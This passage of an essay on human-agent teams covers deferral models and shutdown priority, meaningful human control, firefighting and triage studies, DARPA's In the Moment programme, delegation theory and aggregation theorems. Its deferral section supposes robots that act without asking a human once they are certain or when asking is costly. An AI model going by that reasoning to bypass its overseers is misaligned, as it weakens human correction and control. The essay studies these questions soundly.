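5. If the robot defers, she either allows *x* or switches the robot off, which leaves *o* in place.

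Both players receive ν(*x*) if *x* happens and ν(*o*) if it doesn't. If the agent defers, they therefore receive the value of whichever outcome the human chooses, even when she chooses wrongly.

Suppose plan B is the status quo and the robot proposes plan A. The commander gives survival a single, fixed weight, and the robot assigns a 75% chance to that weight being 0.6 and a 25% chance to it being 0.4.

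| Robot's move | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Carry out A | 0.75 × 0.64 + 0.25 × 0.56 = 0.62 |
| Do nothing, leaving B | 0.75 × 0.56 + 0.25 × 0.64 = 0.58 |
| Defer to a commander who never errs | 0.64 |

These averages assume that a score of 0.64 means the same at both weights. Deferring to the commander is best because she will allow A if her weight is 0.6 and keep B if it is 0.4. A mistake by her would lower the score by 0.08, so the robot should defer as long as she errs less than a quarter of the time. If asking her lowers the score by more than 0.02, for instance through delay, the robot should carry out A even if she never errs.

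Benavoli and colleagues prove general results about when a robot should defer to a human. If asking carries no penalty and the human never errs, an uncertain robot always does best to defer, and a robot that is certain loses nothing by deferring. If the human sometimes errs, a robot that is certain should never defer, because the human can only make the result worse. An uncertain robot has to weigh the human's mistakes against its own uncertainty. If asking carries any penalty, a robot that is certain never asks, even when the human never errs.

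They also simulated 1,000 games in which the robot learned from 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its best estimate of the human's utility never deferred. Robots that also tracked their uncertainty did defer, with little difference between the three tracking methods.

So far the commander has had one utility function. If she has several and must always name a winner, her choices will look error-prone to the robot, and a robot that is also certain of its estimate will never defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues avoid this by letting her say that options are incomparable and giving the robot a separate payoff for each of her utilities. The robot then rules out a move only if another move dominates it, and no move dominates deferring to a human who never errs.

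This result does not require the robot to defer. Suppose carrying out plan A gives the commander utilities of 0.8 for survival and 0.4 for safety, while doing nothing leaves plan B in place and gives 0.4 and 0.8. In the model, the human allows A only if it is better than doing nothing. A commander who finds neither plan better therefore keeps B, so deferring gives the same utilities as doing nothing. None of the three moves dominates another, so the robot may defer, but it may also carry out A without asking. Benavoli and colleagues expect robots to defer more often when people have several utilities, but only because several are harder to estimate than one.

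If the commander has a ranking of the plans that the robot hasn't learned, the robot can learn it by asking her. If she has no ranking either, the robot needs a different reason to ask, which could be her authority over the crew or, if Chang is right, her power to commit to a plan.

A commander may also need to stop a robot that hasn't asked her anything. Benavoli and colleagues propose that a robot should rank actions first by whether they obey the human's shutdown instruction, and use their value for the task only to break ties. A fixed bonus for obedience would not be enough, because the gains from disobeying could add up over many tasks and exceed it.

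### Meaningful human control

The demand for *meaningful human control* came out of the debate about autonomous weapons, where critics feared that nobody would be accountable for a machine's war crimes. Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, describe two conditions for it that Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed:

- *Tracking*: the system responds to the moral reasons of the relevant people.
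- *Tracing*: at least one person who designed or uses the system has a proper moral understanding of what it does, and its actions can be traced back to that understanding.

Tracking excludes plan C, which no permissible weight favours, but it doesn't help to choose between A and B, because a commander has good reasons for each. Tracing is more demanding here, because a commander who sees only the two plans' scores doesn't understand that the robot settled a question her reasons left open. The robot should report that A and B were unranked, even if it then picks one itself.

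A NATO research group adds that people must be able to make informed choices in time to affect the outcome, though they need not approve every action. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) point out that when events move too fast for supervision, people can still keep some control by deciding in advance when and how a machine may act.

*Team design patterns* are reusable plans for who does what and when tasks change hands. *Allocation of Moral Decision-Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2020) sets out four such patterns for moral decisions.

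| Pattern | Who notices the moral decision | Who makes it | A main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human decision-maker | Human, who also supervises the task | Human | She is overloaded or drowsy and misses it |
| Supported | Human, who watches only for moral decisions | Human, after the agent explains the situation | The explanation biases her |
| Coactive | Agent, while the human does other work | Both together | The handover takes too long |
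| Autonomous | Agent | Agent, using values people gave it earlier | The values are wrong or out of date |

In one example of the supported pattern, a surgeon interrupts a surgical robot to deal with a complication. The robot reminds the surgeon what the patient decided about quality of life and explains how each option would affect it. The surgeon then decides, using information they might otherwise have overlooked.

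The Parity Model is closest to the coactive pattern because the machine has to detect the hard choice. The first two patterns rely on a person to do this, which is difficult when a robot with a fixed weight gives no sign that there was a decision to make.

### The firefighting experiment

*Dynamic task allocation* means shifting decisions between human and agent during the work. In *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) tested a version in which the agent keeps the less morally sensitive decisions and passes the more sensitive ones to a human, who can override either allocation.

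In the study, 72 people, mostly young and university-educated, supervised two robots in a simulated burning building with 14 offices. The tasks were based on how the Rotterdam Fire Brigade works with its own robot. Each participant spent up to 15 minutes with each robot, searching for victims and fighting fires.

To predict moral sensitivity, the researchers first asked expert firefighters which features of a situation mattered. Then 54 people rated how morally sensitive various situations were, which produced 1,153 data points. From these the researchers fitted a formula for each of four decisions:

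- whether to search for victims or concentrate on putting out fires
- whether to extinguish a fire or evacuate a mildly injured victim first
- whether to send in firefighters to find the source of the fire
- whether to send in firefighters to rescue a critically injured victim

The formula for the last decision is

M = 6.47 − 0.050R − 1.91T − 0.48D

M is the predicted moral sensitivity, on a scale from 0 to 6. R is the number of minutes until the building could collapse. T is 1 if the temperature is below a safety threshold and 0 if above. D is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire and 0 if not. The formula predicts how people rate a situation, which may be why a victim's closeness to the fire lowers M.

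The researchers also asked the 54 people how comfortable they would be if an agent made each decision. On average, they went from comfortable to uncomfortable at a sensitivity of 4.2. The researchers set the threshold for handing a decision to a human at 3.5 for a cautious robot and 5.0 for a more autonomous one.

Suppose the building could collapse in 40 minutes, the temperature is above the safety threshold and the victim is far from the source. Then M = 6.47 − 0.050 × 40 = 4.47, so the cautious robot hands the decision to a human and the autonomous one keeps it. At the same temperature and distance, the cautious robot starts to hand over with about 59 minutes left, and the autonomous one with about 29. If the temperature were below the threshold, M would be 2.56 with 40 minutes left, and both robots would decide for themselves.

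Both robots always described the situation, the options, the allocation and the predicted sensitivity. In one of the three conditions, participants saw nothing more. In another, they also saw how much each feature had contributed to the prediction. In the third, they also saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option, which the researchers had written beforehand.

| | Cautious robot | Autonomous robot |
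|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions passed to the human | 71% | 19% |
| Trust in the robot's ability (0–7) | 5.92 | 5.65 |
| Trust in the robot's morality (0–7) | 5.81 | 5.44 |
| Meaningful human control (0–100) | 50.6 | 46.9 |

The difference in trust in ability was not statistically significant, but the differences in moral trust and control were. Participants also overrode more of the autonomous robot's allocations. The kind of explanation had no detectable effect on trust or the control score. It did affect overrides, although the overall association was weak. Participants who saw the possible consequences took back more decisions. With the autonomous robot, they did so increasingly often once sensitivity passed 4.1, while the other groups showed no such rise.

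Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people prefer to be more involved. The evidence is fairly thin because only 38 of the 72 participants noticed any difference between the robots, even though the cautious one handed people nearly four times as many decisions as the autonomous one. Of those who noticed, 22 preferred the cautious robot, 11 preferred the autonomous one and 5 had no preference.

When the autonomous robot kept decisions with a sensitivity of 4.2 to 5.0, which the researchers thought a human should make, participants took back only 27% of them. Letting supervisors override an agent's decisions is therefore a poor substitute for asking them to decide.

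The control score also needs careful interpretation, because the scoring favoured the cautious robot. The score is the lowest of five measures: experienced control, knowledge of the situation, understanding of the robot, appropriate overrides and sense of responsibility. Participants lost marks if they failed to take back a sensitive decision from the autonomous robot. They could not make that mistake with the cautious robot, which had already handed such decisions over. But the cautious robot made more demands on people. Experienced control, which includes time pressure and keeping an overview, was the lowest measure in 26% of cases with the cautious robot and 12% with the autonomous one.

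### Moral sensitivity is not unrankedness

A robot that hands over grave choices may also hand over some that have a clear answer, because the formula for M describes the building, the heat and the victim's position but doesn't compare the options. In the simulation, when the temperature is above the threshold, firefighters can safely go in only if the robot has already put out at least one large fire, and otherwise they turn back. If no large fire is out in the case above, sending them in achieves nothing, so waiting is clearly better. The cautious robot still hands the decision over, because M is 4.47.

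The opposite mistake is also possible. Below the temperature threshold, both robots would keep the decision even if they were choosing between two plans as unranked as A and B.

Kozlovski argues that whether to leave a choice to a machine should depend on whether the choice has a right answer, not on how high the stakes are. People already let algorithms make high-stakes choices when trading stocks, approving loans and driving cars. When a choice has a right answer, people are like detectives looking for it, and a machine may be a better detective. When it has none, they are like authors writing the next line of their own story, and they lose something by letting a machine write it.

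Kozlovski is right that stakes and structure are different, but a fire service needs to consider both. Two routes through an empty wing may be unranked, and no commander needs to be the author of that decision. A sensible policy might look like this:

| | One option is better | The options are unranked |
|---|---|---|
| Low moral sensitivity | The robot acts | The robot picks and records that it did |
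| High moral sensitivity | The robot recommends and a human checks | A human chooses, if there is time |

A human check is still useful when one option is better, because the robot may have the facts wrong and the service may want a person to be accountable. Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* takes an opposing view of the choices in the bottom right-hand corner, arguing that it is sometimes good for machines to make tragic choices and leave nobody responsible.

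### Medical triage

Before the firefighting experiment, van der Waa and colleagues studied handovers in a 2021 study with experienced ambulance nurses, who played a doctor in a simulated pandemic with too few beds. The nurses worked with an agent that advised them, took some of the patients, or handled all of them on the nurses' instructions. They felt in control of the team's moral conduct when they soon saw the consequences of its decisions, but felt less control and less responsibility when the consequences emerged much later. They made little use of the agent's explanations during the task, though they called them useful afterwards. The researchers suggest this was because the nurses were short of time or trusted the agent too much.

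Van den Bosch and colleagues later measured control in a similar simulation with 21 participants who had no medical background. Each assigned 16 patients to three intensive care beds, six ward beds or treatment at home, first alone and then under each of the three team designs. A medical expert judged which decisions complied with the ethical guidelines. Compliance was highest when human and agent divided the patients and next highest when the agent only advised. When the agent did all the triage, compliance was not significantly better than when participants worked alone. More patients also survived under the two designs in which people still made decisions, although the researchers had invented the health model that determined survival.

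Full autonomy may have done poorly because of this agent's particular instructions, and a better agent might have done well. The more general lesson is that a person's sense of control is weak evidence that she has any, since participants rated their control about the same under every design, even when the agent made every decision. They also reported a lighter moral burden when the agent decided alone. That relief is a benefit of delegation, but it can also make people less inclined to ask to make decisions themselves again.

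Giving an agent values in advance proved difficult. Participants stated whether age, gender, marital status and profession should affect who got a bed, and the researchers built these answers into each person's agent. The teams' decisions showed no relation to the answers under any design, and the researchers suspect that the way they asked was the cause. Participants also adapted during the task. Some sent a severely ill but fairly fit patient to the ward, against the guidelines, to save an intensive care bed for someone worse off. An agent following earlier instructions can do this only if someone thought of it beforehand.

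### Time pressure

Suppose again that a delay lowers victim survival by 0.1 under either plan, this time because the robot waits for the commander's answer instead of taking A at once. If she also chooses A, the delay only makes the result worse. If she chooses B, the team gets (0.3, 0.8), which is unranked against an immediate A because it scores higher when victim survival has a weight of 0.4 (0.60 to 0.56) but lower when that weight is 0.6 (0.50 to 0.64). Whichever plan she chooses, asking her does not lead to a better result than acting at once and may lead to a worse one, so only her authority or her power to commit could justify the delay.

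A hurried commander may get little use out of either. Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026), in *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making*, reviewed research on time pressure and held two workshops with experts. They report that people under time pressure attend to fewer cues and rely more on intuition. Stress also leads them to consider fewer alternatives and stick to their first choice. Experts' intuitions can be very good, so quick decisions aren't necessarily bad. But a commander with ten seconds may take whichever plan the robot lists first, in which case the robot has in effect made a choice that appears to be hers.

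Neerincx and colleagues conclude that control depends on when people decide and how long they have, as well as on who decides. They give six guidelines for planning teamwork:

- anticipate what is coming
- adapt who does what as urgency and workload change
- prepare routines
- adjust how much information people receive
- keep trust at the right level
- monitor the team continuously

Anticipation and prepared routines are most useful for unranked choices. A robot that can forecast when the crew will reach the stairwell can ask the commander about plans A and B several minutes earlier, when waiting for an answer does no harm. It can also begin any steps the two plans share while the commander thinks.

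For choices that nobody foresees in time, the team can rehearse *plays*, set patterns of joint action like those in a sports playbook. A commander might decide at the start of a shift that if the robot can't rank two plans and gets no answer within ten seconds, it should take the one safer for the crew. The robot would then take B. This gives her more control than asking her a question she has no time to consider.

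## Can an agent be trusted to decide alone where experts disagree?

A commander who can't answer in time may still want the robot to choose as she would have. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds research on agents of this kind through a programme called In the Moment. DARPA wants to find out whether people delegate high-stakes decisions more willingly to an AI system that is aligned with them as individuals. (Its programme page now uses "super intelligence", or SI, where others write AI.)

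The work began in 2023 with battlefield triage, in which a medic with too little time and equipment decides whom to treat first. According to DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023), Matt Turek, the programme's manager at the time, wanted it to cover decisions on which trusted experts disagree and no correct answer exists.

A second phase started in April 2025, according to *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* by Kitware, a software company that builds some of the programme's agents. The new phase adds cybersecurity, where defenders must balance keeping data secret, accurate and available, and it aims at delegation with the human off the loop. Most of the evidence on the approach comes from organisations that DARPA pays. Kitware's *When Resources Are Limited and Stakes Are High* puts the company's contract at $11.5 million.

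### Matching a person's attributes

The programme describes people by their *decision-maker attributes*, which are measurable traits of how someone decides. In DARPA's *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions*, an attribute is whatever shapes an expert's difficult decisions apart from competence, such as values or the way the expert handles uncertainty. There is no fixed list. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, used six:

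- *protocol focus*: following the rules even when an exception seems sensible
- *fairness*: treating people alike whatever their group, identity or past actions
- *risk aversion*: preferring a narrower range of outcomes, even at some cost to the average
- *continuing care*: staying with current patients instead of switching to new ones
- *moral desert*: favouring patients with more moral merit, such as someone hurt while helping others
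- *utilitarianism*: doing the most good for the whole group, even if that means withholding care from patients it is unlikely to help

Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, describe a way for an agent to match a profile of such attributes. Applied to triage, it works like this:

1. Researchers give a person a series of test cases and turn her answers into a target score for each attribute, for example from 0 to 100.
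2. When a new case arises, a language model scores every option on each attribute. Its prompt contains a definition of the attribute and five similar cases with their scores, and the model has to write out its reasoning before it gives a number.
3. A short program calculates how far each option's scores are from the target.
4. The agent takes the closest option.

With scores *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, and targets *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on, the distance is

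√( (*s*₁ − *t*₁)² + (*s*₂ − *t*₂)² + … )

The language model therefore never chooses a patient. Engineers can also store its scores and reuse them for another person's target without running the model again. *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts methods based on language models with older methods, which rely partly on retrieving similar past cases.

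*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a target changed a model's choice of whom to treat first. A car has hit a thief and the person who tried to stop him, and the thief's injuries are worse. With no target, Mistral 7B, a small language model, chose the thief because of his injuries. When its instructions told it to value moral desert highly, it chose the other patient, citing that person's greater "moral merit".

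In that demonstration the target was part of the prompt, but the scoring method would handle the case similarly. Suppose the model gives "treat the thief first" a moral desert score of 10 and "treat the other patient first" a score of 90. For a medic with a target of 80, the distances are 70 and 10, so the agent starts with the other patient. For a medic with a target of 20, it starts with the thief. If the target is 50, both options are 40 away and they tie, but a target of 51 would break the tie. The method can therefore represent a medic who is indifferent between the patients, but not one who sees no ranking between the options and would still see none after a small change to one of them.

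### Measuring the person

Building the profile is harder than the four steps suggest. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, measured traits such as "value of life", the priority someone gives to saving as many people as possible. A medic who scores high on it might treat several moderately injured patients instead of one severely injured patient. Cohn and colleagues estimate that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 test cases per person in each scenario, which is a lot to ask of a working medic.

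They also found that describing each person by a single target number worked badly. Even agents designed to match a person perfectly scored only about 0.3 to 0.5 out of 1 for alignment. They switched to a probability distribution, which records how often the person leans each way as well as her average.

A distribution better describes someone who is torn, but it doesn't predict what she will do in a particular case. The commander whose weight on survival varies slightly around an average of 0.52 chooses plan A over plan B about 66% of the time. A robot that always takes A will therefore agree with her 66% of the time. A robot that copies her distribution, taking A at random 66% of the time, matches her style better but will agree with her only about 55% of the time.

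### How accurately can a model match a target?

Hu and colleagues wrote 62 triage scenarios in which some answers were clearly high on an attribute and others clearly low, then asked models to decide as someone high or low on that attribute would. Llama 2 13B, the best of the four models they tried, picked the intended answer about 50% of the time when the prompt gave no target and 76% to 80% of the time when it did. The researchers also asked each question five times with the high prompt and five times with the low one, counting answers to the opposite prompt as votes against. This raised Llama's accuracy to 83% for high targets and 86% for low ones, but lowered Falcon 7B's accuracy on high targets from 61% to 47%.

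Ravichandran and colleagues ran newer models on the same scenarios. When the prompt included the target, average accuracy ranged from 66% for Llama 3.1 8B to 75% for Qwen2.5 32B. Kaleido-XXL, a model trained specifically to judge values, reached 83%. Its scores ranged from 50% on fairness to 100% on protocol focus, although the dataset has only three protocol-focus scenarios.

Adams and colleagues set a harder test in *Steerable Pluralism*, with targets that could combine up to six attributes at intermediate levels. They used two benchmarks of chatbot replies instead of triage cases. In the first, crowd workers had labelled replies to moral questions for values such as care, loyalty and authority. The second contains pairs of replies rated for qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity. An answer counted as correct if its labels were the closest to the target.

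| Benchmark | Model | Target in the prompt | Scoring method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral questions | Llama 3.2 3B | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Moral questions | Llama 3.3 70B | 54.8% | 58.9% |
| Helpfulness and style | Llama 3.2 3B | 52.0% | 59.0% |
| Helpfulness and style | Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2% | 68.4% |

The scoring method is better than chance, since guessing between two replies would be right half the time, but it is far from reliable. Across every possible target, two small models averaged only 55% to 56%. Using a much larger model hardly helped on the moral questions, perhaps because the labels are rough. All these models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so the results are more useful for comparing methods than for judging what an agent could do now.

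The comparison favours scoring. Models that choose an answer directly tend to pick the one that scores high on every value, whatever the target, so they struggle to imitate someone who gives those values little weight. Scoring reduces this bias because the model only has to recognise that an answer is low on care or fairness, and the distance formula determines the choice.

*Large Language Model Regression for Fine-grained and Aligned Decision-Making in Medical Triage* (Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method improved the average alignment score by 31% over a model with no target. The score is based on the gap between the target and the average attribute value of the agent's choices, so an agent can match a person's average without matching any of their choices. Suppose a medic with a target of 50 favours her own unit's soldier in one case and the stranger in the next.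 An agent that does the reverse has the same average and a perfect score.

### Do people trust an agent that decides as they would?

The simplest evidence is about whether an agent and a person agree on particular decisions. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, recruited 263 civilians with no medical training, mostly through Reddit. Participants worked through four triage scenarios, then saw what an artificial decision-maker had done in similar ones and rated how much they trusted it. Its choices were either the same as theirs or the opposite. One group could click a button to read its explanations, another saw them automatically, and a third got none.

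Agreement multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by 1.87. If half of the participants would otherwise have given a rating of "agree" or better, that would raise the share to about 65%. Leaving out explanations had no statistically significant effect (odds ratio 0.64, *p* = 0.10).

Smith and colleagues also conclude that explanations help most when people already agree with the AI. Their statistical model doesn't support this. The relevant interactions were not significant, and in the estimates, having no explanation lowered trust more among people who disagreed with the decision than among those who agreed.

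Matching an agent to a person's attributes is a less direct way to build trust, and the results were weaker at first. In a study of 32 military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and paramedics, Cohn and colleagues found no significant relationship between alignment and trust. They thought that about 12 test cases per attribute had been too few. Their next study used clearer scenarios that displayed a score for the severity of each patient's injuries. Alignment predicted trust and delegation for "value of life", but not reliably for "quality of life", the priority given to patients who are likely to live well afterwards. When they rescored the same data with a method based on a reference group's answers, alignment predicted trust and delegation for both attributes. Because they developed this scoring method after a disappointing result, it needs to be tested on new data before anyone can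 rely on it.

Newer results are more favourable. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues report on 64 military medical personnel, mostly combat medics. Trust rose with alignment, but the correlation was only about 0.23 when the agent matched several attributes at once, so alignment accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust. The effect on delegation looks much larger. Participants who had to choose between an agent aligned with them and a baseline agent with no alignment target chose the aligned one 85% of the time. The attributes also predicted what people did in a freer virtual-reality exercise, including the order in which they treated patients, which is good evidence that the tests measure more than how people answer questionnaires.

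Kitware gives 85% as a goal for the second phase, but describes that goal in two ways. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes it as raising the preference for aligned agents over baseline ones from 60% to 85%. *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes it as raising the share of human decisions that people delegate to AI from 60% to 85%. The result from McVay and colleagues fits only the first description, because their participants chose between two AI systems. It doesn't show how often a medic would delegate a decision she could make herself.

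Two other publications support the link between attributes and trust. Summerville, Marti and colleagues presented an early version of the idea at a conference in May 2025, in *A Proof-of-Concept Validation of Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes for Trustworthy AI*. A journal article, *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems*, followed in October.

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) used DARPA's methods in a trial with military medics in October 2025. The trial tested whether the medics would delegate to a "medic" whose priorities matched or clashed with their own, for instance on whether to treat an attacker before a victim. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026, describes the trial but gives no results.

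Neither Dstl nor Cohn and colleagues told participants during the exercise that an AI had made the decisions. This keeps opinions about AI from distorting the comparison, but medics in the field would know that an AI was deciding. Smith and colleagues cite one study in which people preferred humans to make life-and-death decisions and another in which people preferred to delegate to an AI, so it is hard to predict how knowing would change the results.

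### Is a matching decision a good one?

*DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) presents the alignment score as a way to establish *appropriate* trust. But the studies measure whether people trust an agent more when it decides as they do. That doesn't show the trust is appropriate, because people would presumably also trust an agent that shared their mistakes.

In an example from the triage poster by Adams and colleagues, a medic has two patients, a soldier from her own unit with substantial internal injuries and an enemy fighter with a severe leg wound. Her rules of engagement require her to treat American and non-American casualties neutrally. When given no target, the model cites those rules and treats the enemy fighter. When given a target of 90 for "ingroup bias", it treats the soldier because he belongs to her unit. Treating him first might be right because of his injuries,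 but the decision counts as a success by the programme's own measure even though the rules exclude the agent's reason for it.

A more defensible design would use attributes only to choose among acceptable options. The agent would first remove options that break the rules or that no permissible weighting favours, then choose the remaining option that best matches the medic's profile. In the rescue example, a robot could use the commander's weight if it lay between 0.4 and 0.6. If her past choices implied a weight of 0.9, the robot would use 0.6. Matching would then be an alternative to picking at random, with the advantage that someone who knows the commander could predict the result.

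Attributes can also conflict. Hu and colleagues define fairness as ignoring what patients have done and moral desert as taking it into account. A medic whose answers give her a target of 80 on both would face this conflict when she meets the thief and the person who tried to stop him.

| First patient | Moral desert | Fairness | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thief | 10 | 90 | 70.7 |
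| The person who tried to stop him | 90 | 10 | 70.7 |

The two options are equally far from her profile. The agent would choose the thief if fairness counted double, and the other patient if moral desert did. The distance formula has the same weakness as scalarisation, because it fixes the weights in advance by counting every attribute equally. Kitware's second-phase agents instead predict how relevant each attribute is to the case at hand. That may well bring their choices closer to the medic's, but they would still rely on a single weighting.

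A German government commission was much more sceptical of automating such choices. In its 2017 rules for automated driving, it held that decisions in genuine dilemmas, such as a choice between one human life and another, depend on the actual situation and on how the people in it behave. It concluded that they can't be clearly standardised, or programmed in a way that is ethically beyond question. It also prohibited distinguishing between potential victims by personal features such as age or sex, but accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

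Supporters of In the Moment could reply that they don't standardise anything, because each agent follows a particular person's priorities. This answers part of the objection, since a hundred agents with a hundred profiles would not impose a single policy on every patient. But each agent would still apply priorities measured before the emergency, and the commission argued that the right response may depend on details nobody foresaw. A language model can take in more of those details than a fixed rule can, but it would still follow the priorities measured beforehand.

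The ban on personal features is a bigger problem for the programme's choice of attributes. Moral desert and loyalty to one's own unit both make a patient's treatment depend on who he is or what he has done. Utilitarianism fits the commission's rules better, at least when it means reducing the number of people hurt. A medic's position differs from a car's because a medic with two patients has to treat one of them first, but that doesn't make every reason for choosing between them acceptable.

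### When is delegation worth the risk?

People often delegate to an expert whose priorities differ from their own, such as a financial adviser who charges high fees, because the expert knows more. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) use decision theory to work out when this makes sense with AI. They consider the agent's *value alignment* (how close its aims are to the person's), *accuracy* (how good its beliefs are) and *reach* (the actions available to it).

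A version of the rescue example shows how accuracy can make up for misalignment. One of the building's two entrances is blocked, and going to that one first would lower either plan's score by 0.3 on both criteria. The commander gives survival a weight of 0.6 and can't tell which entrance is open. The robot can tell, but it gives survival a weight of 0.4, so it prefers plan B.

- If the commander decides alone, she takes plan A and has an even chance of choosing the wrong entrance. Her expected score is 0.64 − 0.15 = 0.49.
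- If the robot decides, it takes plan B through the open entrance. By her weights, that scores 0.56.

She does better by delegating, even though the robot chooses the plan she likes less. Delegation is worthwhile if the robot identifies the open entrance at least about 77% of the time. If there is time, the robot should instead tell her which entrance is open, so she can take plan A for a score of 0.64.

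Herrmann and colleagues call this *context-specific* delegation. *Universal* delegation, in which a person is willing to hand over any decision, demands far more of her. Even when the agent shares her values, she must trust its beliefs totally, which means that whenever she learns that it expects some quantity to be at least a certain amount, she must expect at least that amount too. Herrmann and colleagues prove that if the agent's values may differ from hers, she must also share its preferences between actions once she learns its beliefs and values.

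Small differences in weight can break that condition. A robot with a weight of 0.55 agrees with a commander at 0.6 that plan A is better than plan B. But if someone improves B to (0.46, 0.86), the robot prefers B by 0.64 to 0.62, while the commander still prefers A by the same margin. People therefore shouldn't trust an agent with every decision if it matches a profile only most of the time, however willing they are to delegate to it.

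An agent's wider range of options can count for or against delegating to it. A robot that can enter rooms too hot for any firefighter might save a victim without putting the crew at risk, which would make the choice between A and B unnecessary. But an agent with more options also gets into situations a person would never face, and Herrmann and colleagues mention sophisticated manipulation and high-stakes automated negotiations. The commander therefore has to compare how well the robot would handle the problems it would face with how well she would handle the problems she would face.

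The theory assumes that the person has complete preferences, so it doesn't directly cover a commander who can't rank A and B. One way to extend it is to delegate only if that gives a better expected score at every permissible weight. The robot with the entrance sensor passes this test because its choice of plan B through the open entrance beats anything the commander could do alone by at least 0.07 at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6.

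This weakens the case for matching a person's attributes closely. Within the permissible range, a robot with the wrong weight can leave the commander at most 0.08 worse off in a choice between A and B, while choosing the wrong entrance leaves her 0.3 worse off. If a service has limited time to test its robots before letting them decide alone, it should first check that they get the facts right and stay within the permissible range. Closely matching one commander's style matters less, though it may still determine whether she is willing to use the robot.

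## How can a human and an agent reach one decision from conflicting rankings?

A commander and a robot can both use permissible weights and still rank the plans differently. Suppose the robot gives victim survival a weight of 0.55 and the commander gives it 0.4. They are choosing between the fast plan A, the careful plan B and plan D, a middle course that scores 0.57 at every weight.

| Plan | Robot's score | Commander's score |
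|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| B | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| D | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The robot ranks the plans A, B, D from best to worst, and the commander ranks them B, D, A. Each has a complete ranking, but they agree only that B is better than D. If the team counts one plan as better only when both members do, it can rule out D but can't rank A against B. Improving A slightly to A+ doesn't change this, because the robot still ranks it above B and the commander still ranks it below B.

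Sharing information won't resolve the conflict, because the human and the agent already know all the scores and differ only in how they weight them. *Representing and Aggregating Conflicting Beliefs* argues against assuming that a group has a complete ranking, because its members will almost certainly disagree.

### Why is there no neutral rule?

Endriss and Grandi (2016), in *Graph Aggregation*, study rules that turn the members' rankings into one ranking for the group. They look for rules that meet these conditions:

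- *Unanimity*: if every member considers *x* at least as good as *y*, so does the team. The team must therefore put B at least as high as D.
- *Groundedness*: the team considers *x* at least as good as *y* only if some member does. It can't put D level with B.
- *Independence*: the team's comparison of two options depends only on how the members compare those two. Whether A beats B can't depend on where anyone puts D.
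- *Transitivity*: whatever transitive rankings the members have, the team's ranking is transitive too.

With three or more options, the only rules that meet all these conditions are *oligarchies*. In an oligarchy, the team's ranking consists of the comparisons that all members of a fixed group agree on. Each member can block a comparison but can't impose one. If the group has only one member, the rule is a *dictatorship*.

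A team of two therefore has three possible rules: always follow the robot's ranking, always follow the commander's, or keep only the comparisons on which they agree. It can't divide the comparisons by expertise. Suppose the robot decides between A and B, and the commander decides between A and D. If the robot puts A above B, both put B above D, and the commander puts D above A, the team's ranking is circular.

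A member who decides one pair must decide every pair. If the robot's view prevails on A and B, the team ranks A above B and B above D, so it must also rank A above D, against the commander's view. By independence, the robot must then prevail on A and D whenever the two members disagree in this way. Repeating the argument with other rankings shows that the robot must prevail on every pair. Endriss and Grandi's proof uses a general version of this step.

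Keeping only shared comparisons is the fairest of the three rules, but it may not identify a best plan. Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem shows that if the group's ranking must be complete, only dictatorships meet the conditions. *Classification aggregation* (2026) notes that by 1969 Allan Gibbard had studied complete individual rankings with a partial group ranking. A later result, which Endriss and Grandi credit to Pini and colleagues, requires only that the team's ranking have a top option, at least as good as every other, or a bottom option, at least as bad as every other. Even then, every rule that meets the conditions is a dictatorship. The rescue example shows why for a team of two. The only non-dictatorial rule, keeping shared comparisons, fails the requirement because it leaves A unranked against both B and D, so there is no top or bottom option.

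These theorems are less of an obstacle than they may seem, because the team needs only one plan for one fire and can use more information than the rankings contain. For example, it could add the two members' scores, which gives 1.18 for A, 1.22 for B and 1.14 for D, and so choose B without a dictator. But the sum is meaningful only if both members' scores are on the same scale. It also gives the same ranking as a single weight of 0.475, so the team would be using scalarisation again, with a weight that neither member holds.

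Practical procedures all avoid the theorems by dropping a condition, using information beyond the rankings, or letting one member make the final choice.

### Human veto

The simplest procedure gives the commander a veto:

1. The robot proposes the plan it ranks highest.
2. The commander allows it or blocks it.
3. If she blocks it, the team carries out a fallback plan.

The result depends heavily on the fallback. If the fallback is D, the robot proposes A, the commander blocks it because she slightly prefers D, and the team carries out D, even though both members prefer B to D. A robot that predicted the veto would have proposed B, and the commander would have allowed it.

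If the fallback is plan C, which scores 0.5 at every weight, her veto helps her very little, because she would not use it even against A, her last choice of the original three.

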